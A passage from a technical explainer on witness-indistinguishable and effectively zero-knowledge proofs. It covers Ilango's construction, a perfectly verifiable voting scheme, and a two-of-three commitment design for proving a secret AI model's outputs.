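Ilango proposes a concrete formula for the case where L is ZFC. It is satisfiable only if there is a contradiction of length at most λ in ZFC⁺, which is ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* explains the idea using contradictions in ZFC itself. That simpler version would not work, because Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that ZFC has short proofs that it contains no short contradiction. Ilango conjectures that ZFC has no comparably short proofs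 that ZFC⁺ contains no short contradiction.

### Properties that a test can check

A guarantee about what L cannot prove is relevant to security, which concerns what attackers can do, because a successful attack can itself form part of a proof.

A security property is falsifiable if a test can determine whether a given attacker breaks it. For an encryption scheme, the attacker names two messages, and the test checks whether the attacker can tell their encryptions apart. For witness hiding, the test generates a random puzzle with its solution, proves that the puzzle is solvable, and checks whether the attacker can find a solution from the puzzle and the proof. The existence of a simulator is not falsifiable.

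Suppose an attacker wins the witness-hiding test for one puzzle in ten, although nobody can efficiently solve these puzzles without help. L can prove that this would be impossible if a simulator existed, because the attacker could run the simulator in place of the prover and solve the puzzles alone. (L may need the difficulty of the puzzles as an axiom.) The attacker's success also has a short proof in L, because the test is fast and the proof only has to list its steps. Combining the two proofs gives a short proof in L that no simulator exists. If the prover is effectively zero-knowledge to L, there is no such proof, and so no such attacker. Quanta Magazine compares the situation to a lock that nobody can prove to be breakable. Opening the lock would prove that it is breakable, so nobody can open it.

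The same argument works for every falsifiable property that is provable in L from the existence of a simulator. The guarantee therefore covers puzzles with only one solution, which plain WI does not. Under a stronger version of the assumptions, it also covers tests that take exponential time. Ilango uses this to show that for any search problem with quickly checkable solutions, one can attach a proof that a solution exists without making a solution substantially easier to find in the worst case.

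### The theorem and its assumptions

Ilango's main theorem makes three assumptions: P = BPP, one-message WI proofs exist, and no proof system is optimal, even infinitely often. It has two conclusions, which apply to all claims with quickly checkable witnesses:

1. For every falsifiable property of zero-knowledge, some perfectly sound, one-message proof system without setup has that property.
2. For every logical system L, some proof system of the same kind is effectively zero-knowledge to L.

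P = BPP means that efficient algorithms can solve the same problems without randomness as with it. The theorem needs this because attackers and tests use randomness, while L has to verify an attacker's success rate by a fixed calculation. Only the theorem's first conclusion depends on P = BPP. P = BPP follows from a weaker form of the assumption about the class E that Barak, Ong and Vadhan used for their one-message proofs.

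The assumption about WI proofs holds if, for example, the pairing construction of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai is secure. An effectively zero-knowledge proof built on that construction would also be vulnerable to quantum computers, as the construction itself is.

The "proof systems" in the remaining assumption are logical systems for proving formulas unsatisfiable. A system is optimal if no other has much shorter proofs. Formally, for every other system there is a polynomial p such that whenever that system has a proof of length ℓ, the optimal system proves the same thing in length at most p(ℓ). Jan Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that no optimal system exists. They proved that if the conjecture is true, then for any given L, a fast algorithm can produce formulas ψ_λ that are hard for L. The words "infinitely often" extend the assumption to also rule out systems that meet the optimality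 condition only at infinitely many proof lengths, since the secrecy could fail at those lengths.

Ilango shows that two of the assumptions are close to unavoidable. The first conclusion requires one-message WI proofs, because WI is itself a falsifiable property of zero-knowledge. It also requires that no optimal proof system exists, at least if certain one-way functions exist.

### Proofs that can be passed on

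Designers often prove a protocol secure by simulation, showing that an attacker learns only what it could have learned if a trusted party had done all the work. This covers every kind of leak at once. An effectively zero-knowledge proof has no simulator, so designers can't use this argument. They instead have to specify each attack as a test and show that a simulator, if one existed, would prevent it. Ilango considers this a minor drawback, and Amit Sahai, one of the designers of the pairing construction, told Quanta Magazine that it is hard to think of a real situation where the new guarantee would not suffice. The drawback seems more serious for a protocol whose designers don't know in advance which leaks will matter.

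The prover also loses deniability. A one-message proof convinces everyone who receives it, whereas the transcript of an interactive session doesn't convince others, because the verifier could have simulated it. Ilango points out that one-message zero-knowledge proofs with a shared string have the same drawback.

Passing on a proof can be written as a falsifiable test. For a perfectly sound proof system P*, the attacker receives a proof that some random-looking string is an output of a pseudorandom generator, and wins by producing a proof that the verifier of P* accepts. If the first proof comes from a prover with a simulator, the attacker almost always fails. If it comes from P* itself, the attacker can copy it. So if strong enough pseudorandom generators exist, no perfectly sound one-message system has every falsifiable property of zero-knowledge. This attack does not break effective zero-knowledge,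 because there is no short proof in L that a simulator would prevent it. Such a proof would require proving in L that P* is sound.

Even for witness hiding, the theorem provides a separate proof system for each way of generating puzzles. Ilango conjectures that no single system works for all of them, because a puzzle's description could contain a scrambled program that reveals the solution to anyone who enters a valid proof. But Ilango also conjectures that the version based on ZFC⁺ has every "natural" falsifiable property, roughly those that cryptographers had already studied.

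The loss of deniability is an advantage for public checking. A customer who receives a proof about an AI system's output can forward it to a court, and the court can check it without trusting the customer. But a developer who shows the proof to a regulator in confidence cannot be sure that it will convince only the regulator.

### Criticism and distance from practice

The main theorem shows that a suitable proof system exists for each L but gives no method for finding it. The formula based on ZFC⁺ is a concrete candidate, but its hardness is a conjecture. The assumptions are also asymptotic, so they do not determine how large λ must be to stop a particular attacker. Ilango's paper contains no implementation. *A Cryptography Breakthrough Rooted in Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* (2026), an account by the Institute for Advanced Study, where Ilango now works, quotes him as saying that interaction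 is reasonable on the web, where servers and clients communicate all the time. He wanted to make zero-knowledge compatible with the traditional idea of a written proof.

Ilango suggests that an unsolved mathematical problem might lead to a more efficient version. The Collatz conjecture predicts that a simple rule, applied repeatedly, takes every positive whole number to 1. The formula ψ_λ could be the statement that some λ-bit number takes unusually long to reach 1. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, a successful attack would then amount to a proof that no such number exists. This version would no longer guarantee secrecy once somebody proved that by other means. If such a number did exist, anyone who found it could prove false claims.

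The most detailed criticism comes from Krajíček (2026), one of the two logicians behind the 1989 conjecture. In *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*, he objects that a verifier who reasons within L has to take the soundness of the proofs on trust, since L cannot efficiently prove that the formulas ψ_λ are unsatisfiable. With the ZFC⁺ formula, the verifier has to trust that ZFC⁺ has no contradiction of length λ or less. Few mathematicians would doubt that, but the soundness of the pairing construction doesn't depend on it.

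Krajíček adds that the verifier could adopt "every ψ_λ is unsatisfiable" as a new axiom, and the proofs would then no longer be zero-knowledge relative to the enlarged system. This seems less damaging, because the new axiom lets the verifier prove that there is no simulator but does not give it an attack. If the original L shows that a simulator would prevent some attack, that attack fails whatever axioms the verifier adopts. The greater obstacle to practical use, which Krajíček also points out, is that nobody has proved any of the proposed formulas hard, even assuming that hard ones exist.

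Krajíček also describes how to get ordinary zero-knowledge by using a shared random string to select the formula. This method depends on a different conjecture and brings back a setup, because whoever chose the string could secretly make the formula satisfiable and then prove false claims. Ilango has a related version that is effectively zero-knowledge to every logical system at once, but for each λ its prover and verifier need a fixed piece of advice that no known algorithm computes.

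*SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses unprovability differently, to construct succinct arguments for all claims with quickly checkable witnesses. The security of these arguments depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, a form of P = BPP, and a new assumption that a weak logical system cannot prove certain theorems about the length of proofs. Succinctness would be useful for claims about large computations, but these systems are not perfectly sound.

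## A voting scheme whose authority cannot prove a false tally

An ordinary WI proof can protect a secret without Ilango's extra assumptions if the designer finds a statement with several suitable witnesses. Elections seemed a natural place to try this. Authorities usually prove their tallies with zero-knowledge proofs, which need a shared string or a random oracle. In a 2005 survey, Helger Lipmaa asked whether one-message WI proofs could replace them. Iovino and colleagues, writing with Gina Gallegos-Garcia, answered yes in an October 2016 paper. Later revisions kept the scheme, added a more efficient version for referendums, and narrowed the claim about who can check the result.

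In the obvious scheme, voters encrypt their votes under the authority's public key, and the authority proves the tally using its secret key as the witness. But there is only one such key, so a WI proof may reveal it, which would expose every vote.

### Five algorithms and two conditions

An election has N voters, a set of valid votes, and a tally function F, such as the sum. Iovino and colleagues define a voting scheme as five algorithms:

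1. Setup produces a public key and a secret key for the authority.
2. Cast turns a vote into a ballot, using the public key and the voter's number. The voter sends the ballot to a public bulletin board.
3. VerifyBallot checks whether a ballot is well formed.
4. EvalTally computes the tally and a proof, using the authority's secret key.
5. VerifyTally checks the proof against the public key, the ballots and the tally.

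Anyone can run the two verification algorithms. A voter's entry counts as blank if the voter abstained, chose no candidate, or sent a ballot that fails VerifyBallot. Observers also check that the authority has blanked only invalid ballots. The tally may be blank only if every entry is blank.

A scheme is verifiable if it meets two conditions for every public key, including one that a dishonest authority designed:

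1. For every list of ballots there are votes m₁, …, m_N such that any tally that passes VerifyTally, with any proof, equals F(m₁, …, m_N).
2. If honest voters cast ballots that pass VerifyBallot, any tally that passes VerifyTally is one that their votes allow. For example, if three honest voters vote 1, the authority cannot claim a sum below 3.

Because the votes m₁, …, m_N depend only on the key and the ballots, the authority cannot get two different tallies accepted for the same list. But that condition alone would permit a useless scheme in which VerifyTally accepts only a tally of 0, since N votes of 0 would be consistent with every accepted tally. The condition about honest voters excludes that scheme. Neither condition involves probability or computing power, so a scheme that meets both has perfect verifiability.

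Iovino and colleagues also strengthen the usual requirement that an honest authority's tally must pass verification. The tally must pass even if dishonest voters submit malformed ballots, as long as those ballots pass VerifyBallot. Otherwise, a few such ballots could leave an honest authority with a result that nobody accepts.

### Three columns of encrypted votes

The authority generates three key pairs and publishes the public keys and a perfectly binding commitment Z to 1. The encryption scheme must always decrypt an honestly generated ciphertext correctly, and each public key must have only one secret key. The encryption scheme behind the commitments of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai has both properties.

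A voter encrypts the vote three times, once under each key, and adds a WI proof of the statement

"all three ciphertexts contain the same valid vote, OR Z contains 0".

The ballots therefore form a table with one row per voter and one column per key. The authority decrypts the first two columns, applies F to each, and obtains the same tally y from both. It then makes a WI proof of the statement

"for two different columns, I have correctly generated secret keys, and each column decrypts to votes whose tally is y".

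The authority could use keys 1 and 2, keys 1 and 3, or keys 2 and 3, so this statement has three witnesses. Any two of these pairs share a key, which prevents the authority from proving two different tallies. But no key belongs to all three pairs, so under WI the proof cannot reveal any of them.

Two columns would not be enough. A proof about both columns would have only one witness, while a proof about either column would have two witnesses but would let the authority choose between columns that disagreed.

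### Why only one tally can pass

Suppose Anna votes 1 and Ben votes 0. Carla is working with the authority, which has dishonestly put 0 in Z. Carla can therefore prove the clause about Z and put different votes in the three columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The authority can prove that the sum is 2. To prove that it is 1, the authority would need two columns that each add up to 1, but only one does. The statement is false, so by perfect soundness no proof of it passes.

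A proof of tally y requires two columns with tally y, and a proof of tally y′ requires two columns with tally y′. There are only three columns, so by the pigeonhole principle the two pairs share at least one. Each public key has only one secret key, so the shared column decrypts in only one way and has only one tally. Hence y = y′.

The argument does not use Z, and Iovino and colleagues point out that it holds even if the commitment scheme is insecure. The side fact "Z contains 0" appears only in the ballot proofs, so a dishonestly chosen Z lets malformed ballots through but does not help the authority prove a false tally.

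Honest votes count because the tally proof establishes that the authority generated the two keys correctly. Anna's and Ben's ballots therefore decrypt to their real votes in both columns, and the sum must be 1 or 2 whatever Carla does. VerifyTally also rejects a blank tally unless every ballot is blank. A simpler scheme in the first version by Iovino and colleagues lacks this protection, so a dishonest authority can falsely report an error instead of a result.

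If Ben joined the conspiracy and put 1, 0 and 0 in the three columns, the sums would be 3, 2 and 1, and the authority could not prove any tally. The election would then have no result, but an authority can always cause that by refusing to publish one.

The ballots allow only one tally, but more than one set of votes can sometimes explain it. Suppose Ben's ballot contains 1, 0 and 1, and Carla's contains 0, 1 and 1. With Anna's vote, the sums are 2, 2 and 3, so only a tally of 2 can pass. Column 1 counts a 1 from Ben and a 0 from Carla, while column 2 counts the reverse. The formal definition requires unique votes m₁, …, m_N, but a sum can't guarantee this because different votes can have the same total. The proof in the appendix shows only that a single tally can pass and that some votes explain it, which is enough to prevent a false result.

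### Why the votes stay secret

The authority can decrypt every ballot, so secrecy depends on its honesty. In the test of secrecy against everyone else, an attacker names two lists of votes with the same tally, receives the ballots, tally and proof for one of them, and has to guess which list it was. The attacker may also include some ballots of its own, malformed or not. Iovino and colleagues prove that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance if the Decision Linear assumption holds.

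Take the lists 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, in which Anna and Ben have exchanged votes. The argument starts by imagining an authority that puts 0 in Z. Nobody can detect this, because the commitment hides its contents. The ballot proofs can then use the clause about Z as well, so the three columns no longer have to agree. The votes can now change one column at a time, as long as the tally proof is not using that column:

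| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Keys in the tally proof | Why no efficient test detects the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 2 | |
| Step 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | Encryption under key 3 |
| Step 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 and 3 | WI |
| Step 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 and 3 | Encryption under key 2 |
| Step 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 3 | WI |
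| Step 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 3 | Encryption under key 1 |
| Step 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | WI |

Encryption hides a change of votes only from someone who doesn't have the secret key for that column, so the tally proof must stop using a key before the votes under that key change. Every column adds up to 2 at every step, so the tally proof always proves a true statement. At the end, Z contains 1 again.

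While Z contains 0, one of the attacker's own ballots could pass with 1, 1 and 0, and the sum of column 3 would then differ from the others when the tally proof started to use it. But such a ballot cannot pass when Z contains 1, so an attacker who managed to produce one would reveal what Z contains. The commitment makes this infeasible.

For sums and similar functions, Iovino and colleagues show that the scheme has a kind of simulator. Given only the total, the simulator invents votes that add up to it, encrypts them, and proves their tally. Observers therefore learn nothing about the honest votes beyond what they could work out from the total. The simulator doesn't conflict with Goldreich and Oren's theorem, because it proves only true statements and has witnesses for them.

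### The origin of the technique

Iovino and colleagues credit the idea of creating extra witnesses in this way to *Verifiable Functional Encryption*, a 2016 paper by Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues. In functional encryption, an authority issues keys that each reveal one function of an encrypted message. A bank could encrypt its records, for example, and give an auditor a key that shows only certain transactions. But as Badrinarayanan and colleagues pointed out, the usual definitions assume that whoever creates the keys and ciphertexts is honest, which defeats the purpose of an audit.

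The definition of verifiable functional encryption requires every ciphertext that passes a public check to correspond to a single message x. Any key for a function f that passes its own check must then reveal f(x). This must hold even if the bank generated everything dishonestly, so the bank's answers to different questions must all be consistent with the same records.

Proofs about two out of three copies don't achieve this. Suppose someone commits to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, pretending that they are three copies of one number, and then answers questions about it. Each time, they prove that the answer is correct for two of the three:

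- The number is at most 2, which is true of 1 and 2.
- The number is at least 2, which is true of 2 and 3.
- The number is odd, which is true of 1 and 3.

All three proofs pass, but no number fits all three answers. The scheme could instead require the prover to show that two copies are equal and that both give the stated answer. This would make the answers consistent, but the argument for secrecy would fail. Once one copy has changed, the other two are the only equal pair, so the proof depends on both and neither can change.

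Badrinarayanan and colleagues solve the problem with four parallel encryption schemes and a commitment that prevents irregular ciphertexts from coexisting with ordinary function keys. Their security argument also holds only if the attacker chooses the two test messages before seeing the public key. Iovino and colleagues avoid this restriction because an election authority never gives out secret keys and only has to prove one tally.

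WI proofs are unavoidable in this setting because any verifiable functional encryption scheme for a suitable family of functions can be turned into a one-message WI proof system, as Badrinarayanan and colleagues show. A version whose security relied on a simulator cannot exist, because it would yield one-message zero-knowledge proofs, which are impossible. Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues (2022) later used these schemes in *A note on VRFs from Verifiable Functional Encryption* to build verifiable random functions, whose owner can prove that a value is correct while the values not yet revealed still look random.

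### Reusing the keys

Inconsistent answers can also occur in elections if the authority uses the same keys more than once. Suppose again that Z contains 0. Carla's ballot contains 1, 1 and 0, Ben's contains 1, 0 and 1, and both reuse their ballots in three elections. Anna votes 1 whenever she takes part:

| Voters taking part | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Only provable sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
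| Anna and Carla | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna and Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben and Carla | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judging by the elections with Anna, Ben's and Carla's ballots are each worth 1. Together they should give a tally of 2, but the authority can only prove a tally of 1. The definition of verifiability permits this because it allows a different set of votes to explain each list of ballots.

Iovino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a malformed ballot that contributes to a total of 2 in one two-voter election and a total of 0 in another. Their scheme rules out this case when votes are 0 or 1, because the ballot would need a 1 in two columns and a 0 in two others, and there are only three columns. They warn that worse inconsistencies could arise if the elections used different tally functions, as in the example with the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

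In their model, the authority generates new keys for every election, and an honest authority never puts 0 in Z. An AI developer would want to use one commitment to its weights for many outputs, so a scheme for that purpose would have to allow that reuse.

### Who has to trust the bulletin board

In the 2016 abstract, Iovino and colleagues describe the scheme as the first of its kind to combine privacy with perfect universal verifiability and no trust assumptions. They repeat this in a February 2017 revision. In the 2020 version, they say that universal verifiability requires a trusted bulletin board, and they claim only perfect individual verifiability without one.

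The main scheme did not change, and voters already sent their ballots to a public board in the first version. But the new wording is more accurate. Both conditions in the definition concern one particular list of ballots, and neither ensures that everyone sees the same list. A dishonest board could show Anna and Carla different ones:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
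| List shown to Anna | 1 | 0 | blank | 1 |
| List shown to Carla | blank | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The authority announces a sum of 1 and gives each of them a valid proof for the list they see. Anna and Carla both find their own ballots and verify the tally, but the announced result is a tie instead of a two-to-one victory. They would discover the fraud only by comparing lists. No improvement to the proof system can prevent this, because both statements being proved are true.

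*Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board* (Rausch, Huber and Küsters, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found attacks of this kind on three prominent systems, Helios, Belenios and Civitas. The paper adds two more types of attack in which the board misleads voters even though each voter can find their own ballot and everyone can verify the tally. A dishonest board can also threaten secrecy, because if it drops every ballot except Anna's, even an honest authority's tally reveals how Anna voted.

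Rausch and colleagues address this with an accountable board. If the board gives people contradictory lists, those people can obtain cryptographic evidence that identifies at least one culprit. The resulting voting system is the first proven to be both verifiable and private when the whole board may be malicious, though the privacy proof assumes an attacker who will not risk being caught.

Accountability detects fraud afterwards and typically relies on cryptographic assumptions, such as the security of digital signatures. Adding an accountable board to the scheme of Iovino and colleagues would leave the tally proof perfectly sound, but the claim that everyone had checked the same election would be only as reliable as the evidence from the board.

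### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition assumes that each ballot belongs to one eligible voter and that nobody can vote for someone else. Voters could sign their ballots, but someone with unlimited computing power could forge the signatures. Iovino and colleagues mention a private trusted setup as an alternative that avoids computational assumptions. The complete election would then depend on either a computational assumption or a trusted setup, though the tally proof needs neither.

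The definition also doesn't cover a dishonest voting device. If Anna chooses 1 and her phone encrypts 0, the ballot is well formed and every proof passes. End-to-end verifiability includes protection against this. In *An Efficient E2E Verifiable E-voting System without Setup Assumptions*, Kiayias, Zacharias and Zhang (2017) say that end-to-end verifiability is widely seen as critical for the adoption of electronic voting.

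An earlier scheme by the same three researchers, which Iovino and colleagues compare with their own, provides end-to-end verifiability, including eligibility, and requires trust only in the bulletin board. The earlier scheme has a small chance of accepting a wrong tally, which depends on how many honest voters complete the procedure, and an outsider who wants the full guarantee has to collect receipts from voters. Iovino and colleagues' scheme has perfect soundness but covers less of the election, so an official might reasonably prefer the earlier one despite its small chance of error.

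Voters can also sell their votes. A voter who keeps the random numbers used to encrypt their ballot can show them to a buyer, who can then confirm the vote. Iovino and colleagues leave this problem aside and say that perfect verifiability seems incompatible with preventing it. Their definition of privacy also does not cover attacks in which one voter copies another's ballot to learn something from the tally.

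When there is only one authority, it can read all the votes. Iovino and colleagues sketch a version with several authorities, in which each voter splits their vote into random shares, one for each authority. With two authorities, a vote of 1 might become 7 and −6. Each authority adds up the shares it receives and proves that its total is correct, and anyone can add the totals to get the result. The votes stay secret if at least one authority is honest, and the authorities never have to communicate with each other.

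This version loses perfect verifiability. Its proofs include an extra clause that is true only if an authority committed to all the ballots before the voters cast them. A dishonest authority would have to guess the random numbers in every honest voter's ballot, so even one honest voter makes its chance of success negligible, though not zero. Iovino and colleagues give no formal definitions or proofs for this version.

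### What it costs

The general scheme works for any tally function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. The tally proof must cover every gate in the circuits for decryption and counting, and Iovino and colleagues concede that this may be prohibitively inefficient.

The referendum version of the scheme, for votes of 0 or 1, uses a proof system by Groth and Sahai that handles equations between group elements without translating them into gates. That system normally needs a shared string, but the scheme removes this need with the two-key method of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai. A voter encrypts the fixed group element g for a 1 and the identity element for a 0. Multiplying the decrypted votes gives g raised to the number of 1s, and the authority finds this number by trying the possible values.

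The tally equations show that each of the two secret keys matches one of the public keys, but not that the two keys are different. VerifyTally must therefore separately check that no two public keys are equal. A program that left out this check would undermine the pigeonhole argument.

For N ballots that are not blank, the costs are:

| | Size in group elements | Pairings needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
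| Public key | 12 | |
| One ballot | 670 | 2,130 |
| Tally proof | 139 + 1,836N | 414 + 6,264N |

The three ciphertexts make up only 9 of the 670 elements in a ballot. The rest is the WI proof, which involves 34 secret values and 37 equations and appears twice, once under each commitment key.

With 10,000 voters, the tally proof has about 18.4 million group elements, and checking the whole election takes about 84 million pairings. If a group element takes 100 bytes and a pairing takes one millisecond, the tally proof is about 1.8 gigabytes and a single processor core needs about 23 hours for the check. Several computers could share the work, since each ballot has its own proof. Iovino and colleagues call this version practical, but they support this with operation counts, not measured times.

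They would like the work of checking to grow more slowly than the number of voters, and suggest succinct arguments as a possible way to do this. The guarantee would then hold only against authorities with limited computing power.

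## Designing a witness-indistinguishable proof for a secret model

The technique behind the voting scheme can also serve an AI developer with a secret model, although nobody appears to have published a witness-indistinguishable proof system designed for AI models. The closest construction is the verifiable function commitment in *Verifiable Random Functions from Non-Interactive Witness-Indistinguishable Proofs* (Bitansky, 2017), which works for arbitrary circuits. A circuit can represent any model that runs in integer arithmetic, so the construction covers such models in principle. Its application to a secret model here is a worked illustration.

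A toy model is enough to show what works and what doesn't. Its weights are two numbers, w₁ and w₂, and on input x it returns

M(w, x) = w₁ × x + w₂ modulo 7.

Weights, inputs and outputs all run from 0 to 6, so there are 49 possible settings of the weights. The developer's secret weights are (2, 1). On input 3 the model returns 0, because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.

### If the weights are public

If the developer publishes the weights, there is no secret to protect, and anyone can check the answer by computing 2 × 3 + 1. Goldreich and Oren's theorem doesn't apply to claims this easy to check. The developer can send nothing, which is trivially zero-knowledge.

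A proof may still save outsiders some work. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* that a client who reruns a model loses the benefit of outsourcing it. Their protocol lets the client check the main part of a public transformer (the usual type of language model) without repeating its large matrix multiplications. The protocol does not keep the model confidential. It also needs a trusted registrar to record the right weights and, for some checks, two computers that do not collude. Someone with the public weights and enough hardware can avoid both requirements by rerunning the model.

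### One commitment to secret weights

Research on secret models usually starts from a single commitment. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) called this arrangement "public input, hidden weights" and published a hash of the weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the network's wiring is public, and the prover commits to every value the network computes during a run. The weights are also committed to beforehand, and the protocol assumes that this commitment was computed correctly.

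If the developer makes a perfectly binding commitment c to the weights (2, 1), every witness contains those weights, so a proof about c could reveal them and still be witness-indistinguishable. Bitansky considers the same design for other functions and rejects it for this reason.

With a perfectly hiding commitment, WI protects the weights, but the statement being proved is too weak because any of the 49 settings could open c. Each of the seven possible outputs on input 3 comes from seven settings, so all seven claims about the output are true, and perfect soundness doesn't rule out any of them.

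Requiring the developer to know an opening of the commitment would help, but outsiders would then have to rely on a hardness assumption and on nobody having a trapdoor.

Bitansky avoided both of these failures by noticing that a verifier needs fixed outputs but not a fixed description of the function that produces them. Different weights can give the same outputs on the inputs that matter.

### Three commitments

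The developer commits to the same weights three times, using a perfectly binding scheme and a new random string each time, and publishes c₁, c₂ and c₃. To show that the model returns y on x, it gives a one-message WI proof that two of the three commitments contain weights that return y on x. In symbols, there are two different positions i and j, weights w and w′, and random strings r and r′ such that

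cᵢ = Com(w; r), cⱼ = Com(w′; r′) and M(w, x) = M(w′, x) = y.

The developer can use commitments 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, so an honest developer has three witnesses. The voting scheme uses the same two-out-of-three technique. Bitansky says the construction was inspired by a method for verifiable program obfuscation, which Badrinarayanan and colleagues published in the same paper as their verifiable functional encryption. Bitansky's construction is simpler than the voting scheme because the developer makes all the commitments itself, so there are no ballots from strangers to check and no need for the extra commitment Z. The developer needs only two of the three random strings to make its proofs, and can delete the third.

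Each input has at most one provable output. Each commitment contains at most one setting of the weights, so it contributes at most one output on x. A proof of y requires two of the three outputs to equal y, so at most one can equal any other value. By perfect soundness, no proof of another value can pass.

This holds for any three strings the developer publishes, including strings that are not commitments to anything. It also holds however many questions the developer answers, because the argument applies to each input separately. Two commitments would not be enough, for the same reasons that two columns are not enough in the voting scheme.

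### A majority, and not necessarily one model

The statement does not require w and w′ to be equal. A dishonest developer can put different weights in the three commitments:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Output of (3, 5) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Output of (5, 5) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Provable output | 5 | 3 | none | 0 | none | none | none |

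The developer can prove an output of 5 on input 0, 3 on input 1 and 0 on input 3, but no single toy model gives all three answers. An auditor who worked out the weights from the first two answers would get (5, 5) and expect 6 on input 3, but the developer can prove only 0 there. On the other four inputs, the developer cannot prove any output and has to refuse to answer.

The three commitments therefore fix the majority answer of up to three models. This still restricts the developer strongly, because it cannot change an answer after seeing the question. But outsiders cannot conclude that a single model with the public architecture produced all the answers. Iovino and colleagues describe the same weakness in elections that reuse keys, and suggest a stronger definition in which a ballot represents one vote regardless of the other ballots. The equivalent here would require a single setting of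 the weights to explain every answer the developer can prove.

Requiring the two models to have equal weights would achieve this, but the argument for secrecy would then fail, as it does for verifiable functional encryption. Badrinarayanan and colleagues add that using more copies does not help. Proving secrecy requires going from a majority of copies with one secret to a majority with another, and at some point in between, neither secret has a majority.

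Their verifiable functional encryption does solve the problem, because it also provides what they call functional commitments. Someone commits to a message m and can later reveal f(m) for a function f, with evidence that it is correct. If m is the weights and f is "run the model on input x", then one setting of the weights is consistent with every answer. Each answer needs its own function key. If the number of keys is limited in advance, the scheme can rest on the Decision Linear assumption. Supporting unlimited keys and arbitrary circuits requires program obfuscation.

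When it publishes the commitments, a developer could instead add one zero-knowledge proof that all three contain the same weights. That proof would need a shared string or a random oracle. If that setup were corrupt, outsiders could no longer be sure there was only one model, but each input would still have at most one provable output.

### Why outsiders cannot tell two models apart

Suppose outsiders have asked only about input 3 and received the answer 0. The weights (2, 1) and (3, 5) both give this answer. To show that nobody can tell which of them the developer committed to, one changes the commitments one at a time, and always changes a commitment that the proofs are not using:

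| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Commitments opened in the proofs | Why no efficient test detects the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 and 2 | |
| Step 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | 1 and 2 | c₃ hides its contents |
| Step 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | 1 and 3 | WI |
| Step 3 | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | 1 and 3 | c₂ hides its contents |
| Step 4 | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | 2 and 3 | WI |
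| Step 5 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | 2 and 3 | c₁ hides its contents |
| Step 6 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | 1 and 2 | WI |

The statement being proved is true at every step, because both models return 0 on input 3. If the developer had also answered 3 on input 1, the argument would fail at step 2. The weights (2, 1) return 3 on input 1 but the weights (3, 5) return 1, so commitments 1 and 3 could not serve as a witness for that answer.

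With many answers, each WI step consists of many small changes, one for every proof. Suppose the developer gives Q answers, and no attacker detects any single change with an advantage greater than ε. The total advantage is then at most

3ε + 3Qε.

For a billion answers and ε = 2^−80, this is below 2^−48. In Bitansky's definition, the attacker picks the two models beforehand but may choose its questions after seeing the commitments. The guarantee covers any two models of the same size that agree on every question the attacker asks.

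### When the answers themselves reveal the model

After the answer 0 on input 3, seven of the 49 settings are still possible, and the proofs do not help anyone choose among them. A second answer, 3 on input 1, leaves only one. Subtracting the two equations gives 2 × w₁ = 0 − 3, which is 4 modulo 7, so w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1. Any two answers at different inputs determine the weights. No proof system can prevent this, because the outsider needs only the answers, so the developer would have to limit those instead.

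A large model has far more possible settings. If it has 30 billion one-byte weights, each setting is 240 billion bits long. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most about 8,300 bits, so it would take at least 29 million answers to single out a typical setting from all the possible ones. A large service could give that many answers in a day.

Even before that point, the three commitments may protect less than this count suggests, because the proofs may reveal anything that all the models with the same answers have in common. For example, renumbering the units in a hidden layer of a neural network and moving their connections to match gives different weights that compute exactly the same function. The developer therefore always has a second model for the argument, but if renumbered versions were the only alternatives, the proofs could reveal everything except the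 numbering.

The guarantee can also fail to protect weights that are still secret. Suppose a model has one secret weight w between 0 and 10 and answers some question with 2^w modulo 23. The answer 9 determines w, since only 2⁵ gives 9. In a large group, the answer would still determine w, but nobody could compute w from it in practice. Because no other model gives the same answer, the three-commitment design guarantees nothing, and a proof could contain w itself. A zero-knowledge proof would keep w as hard to find as it was from the answer alone. Similarly, a language model's answers may determine a good deal about its weights that nobody could work out in practice.

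### Committing to programs instead of weights

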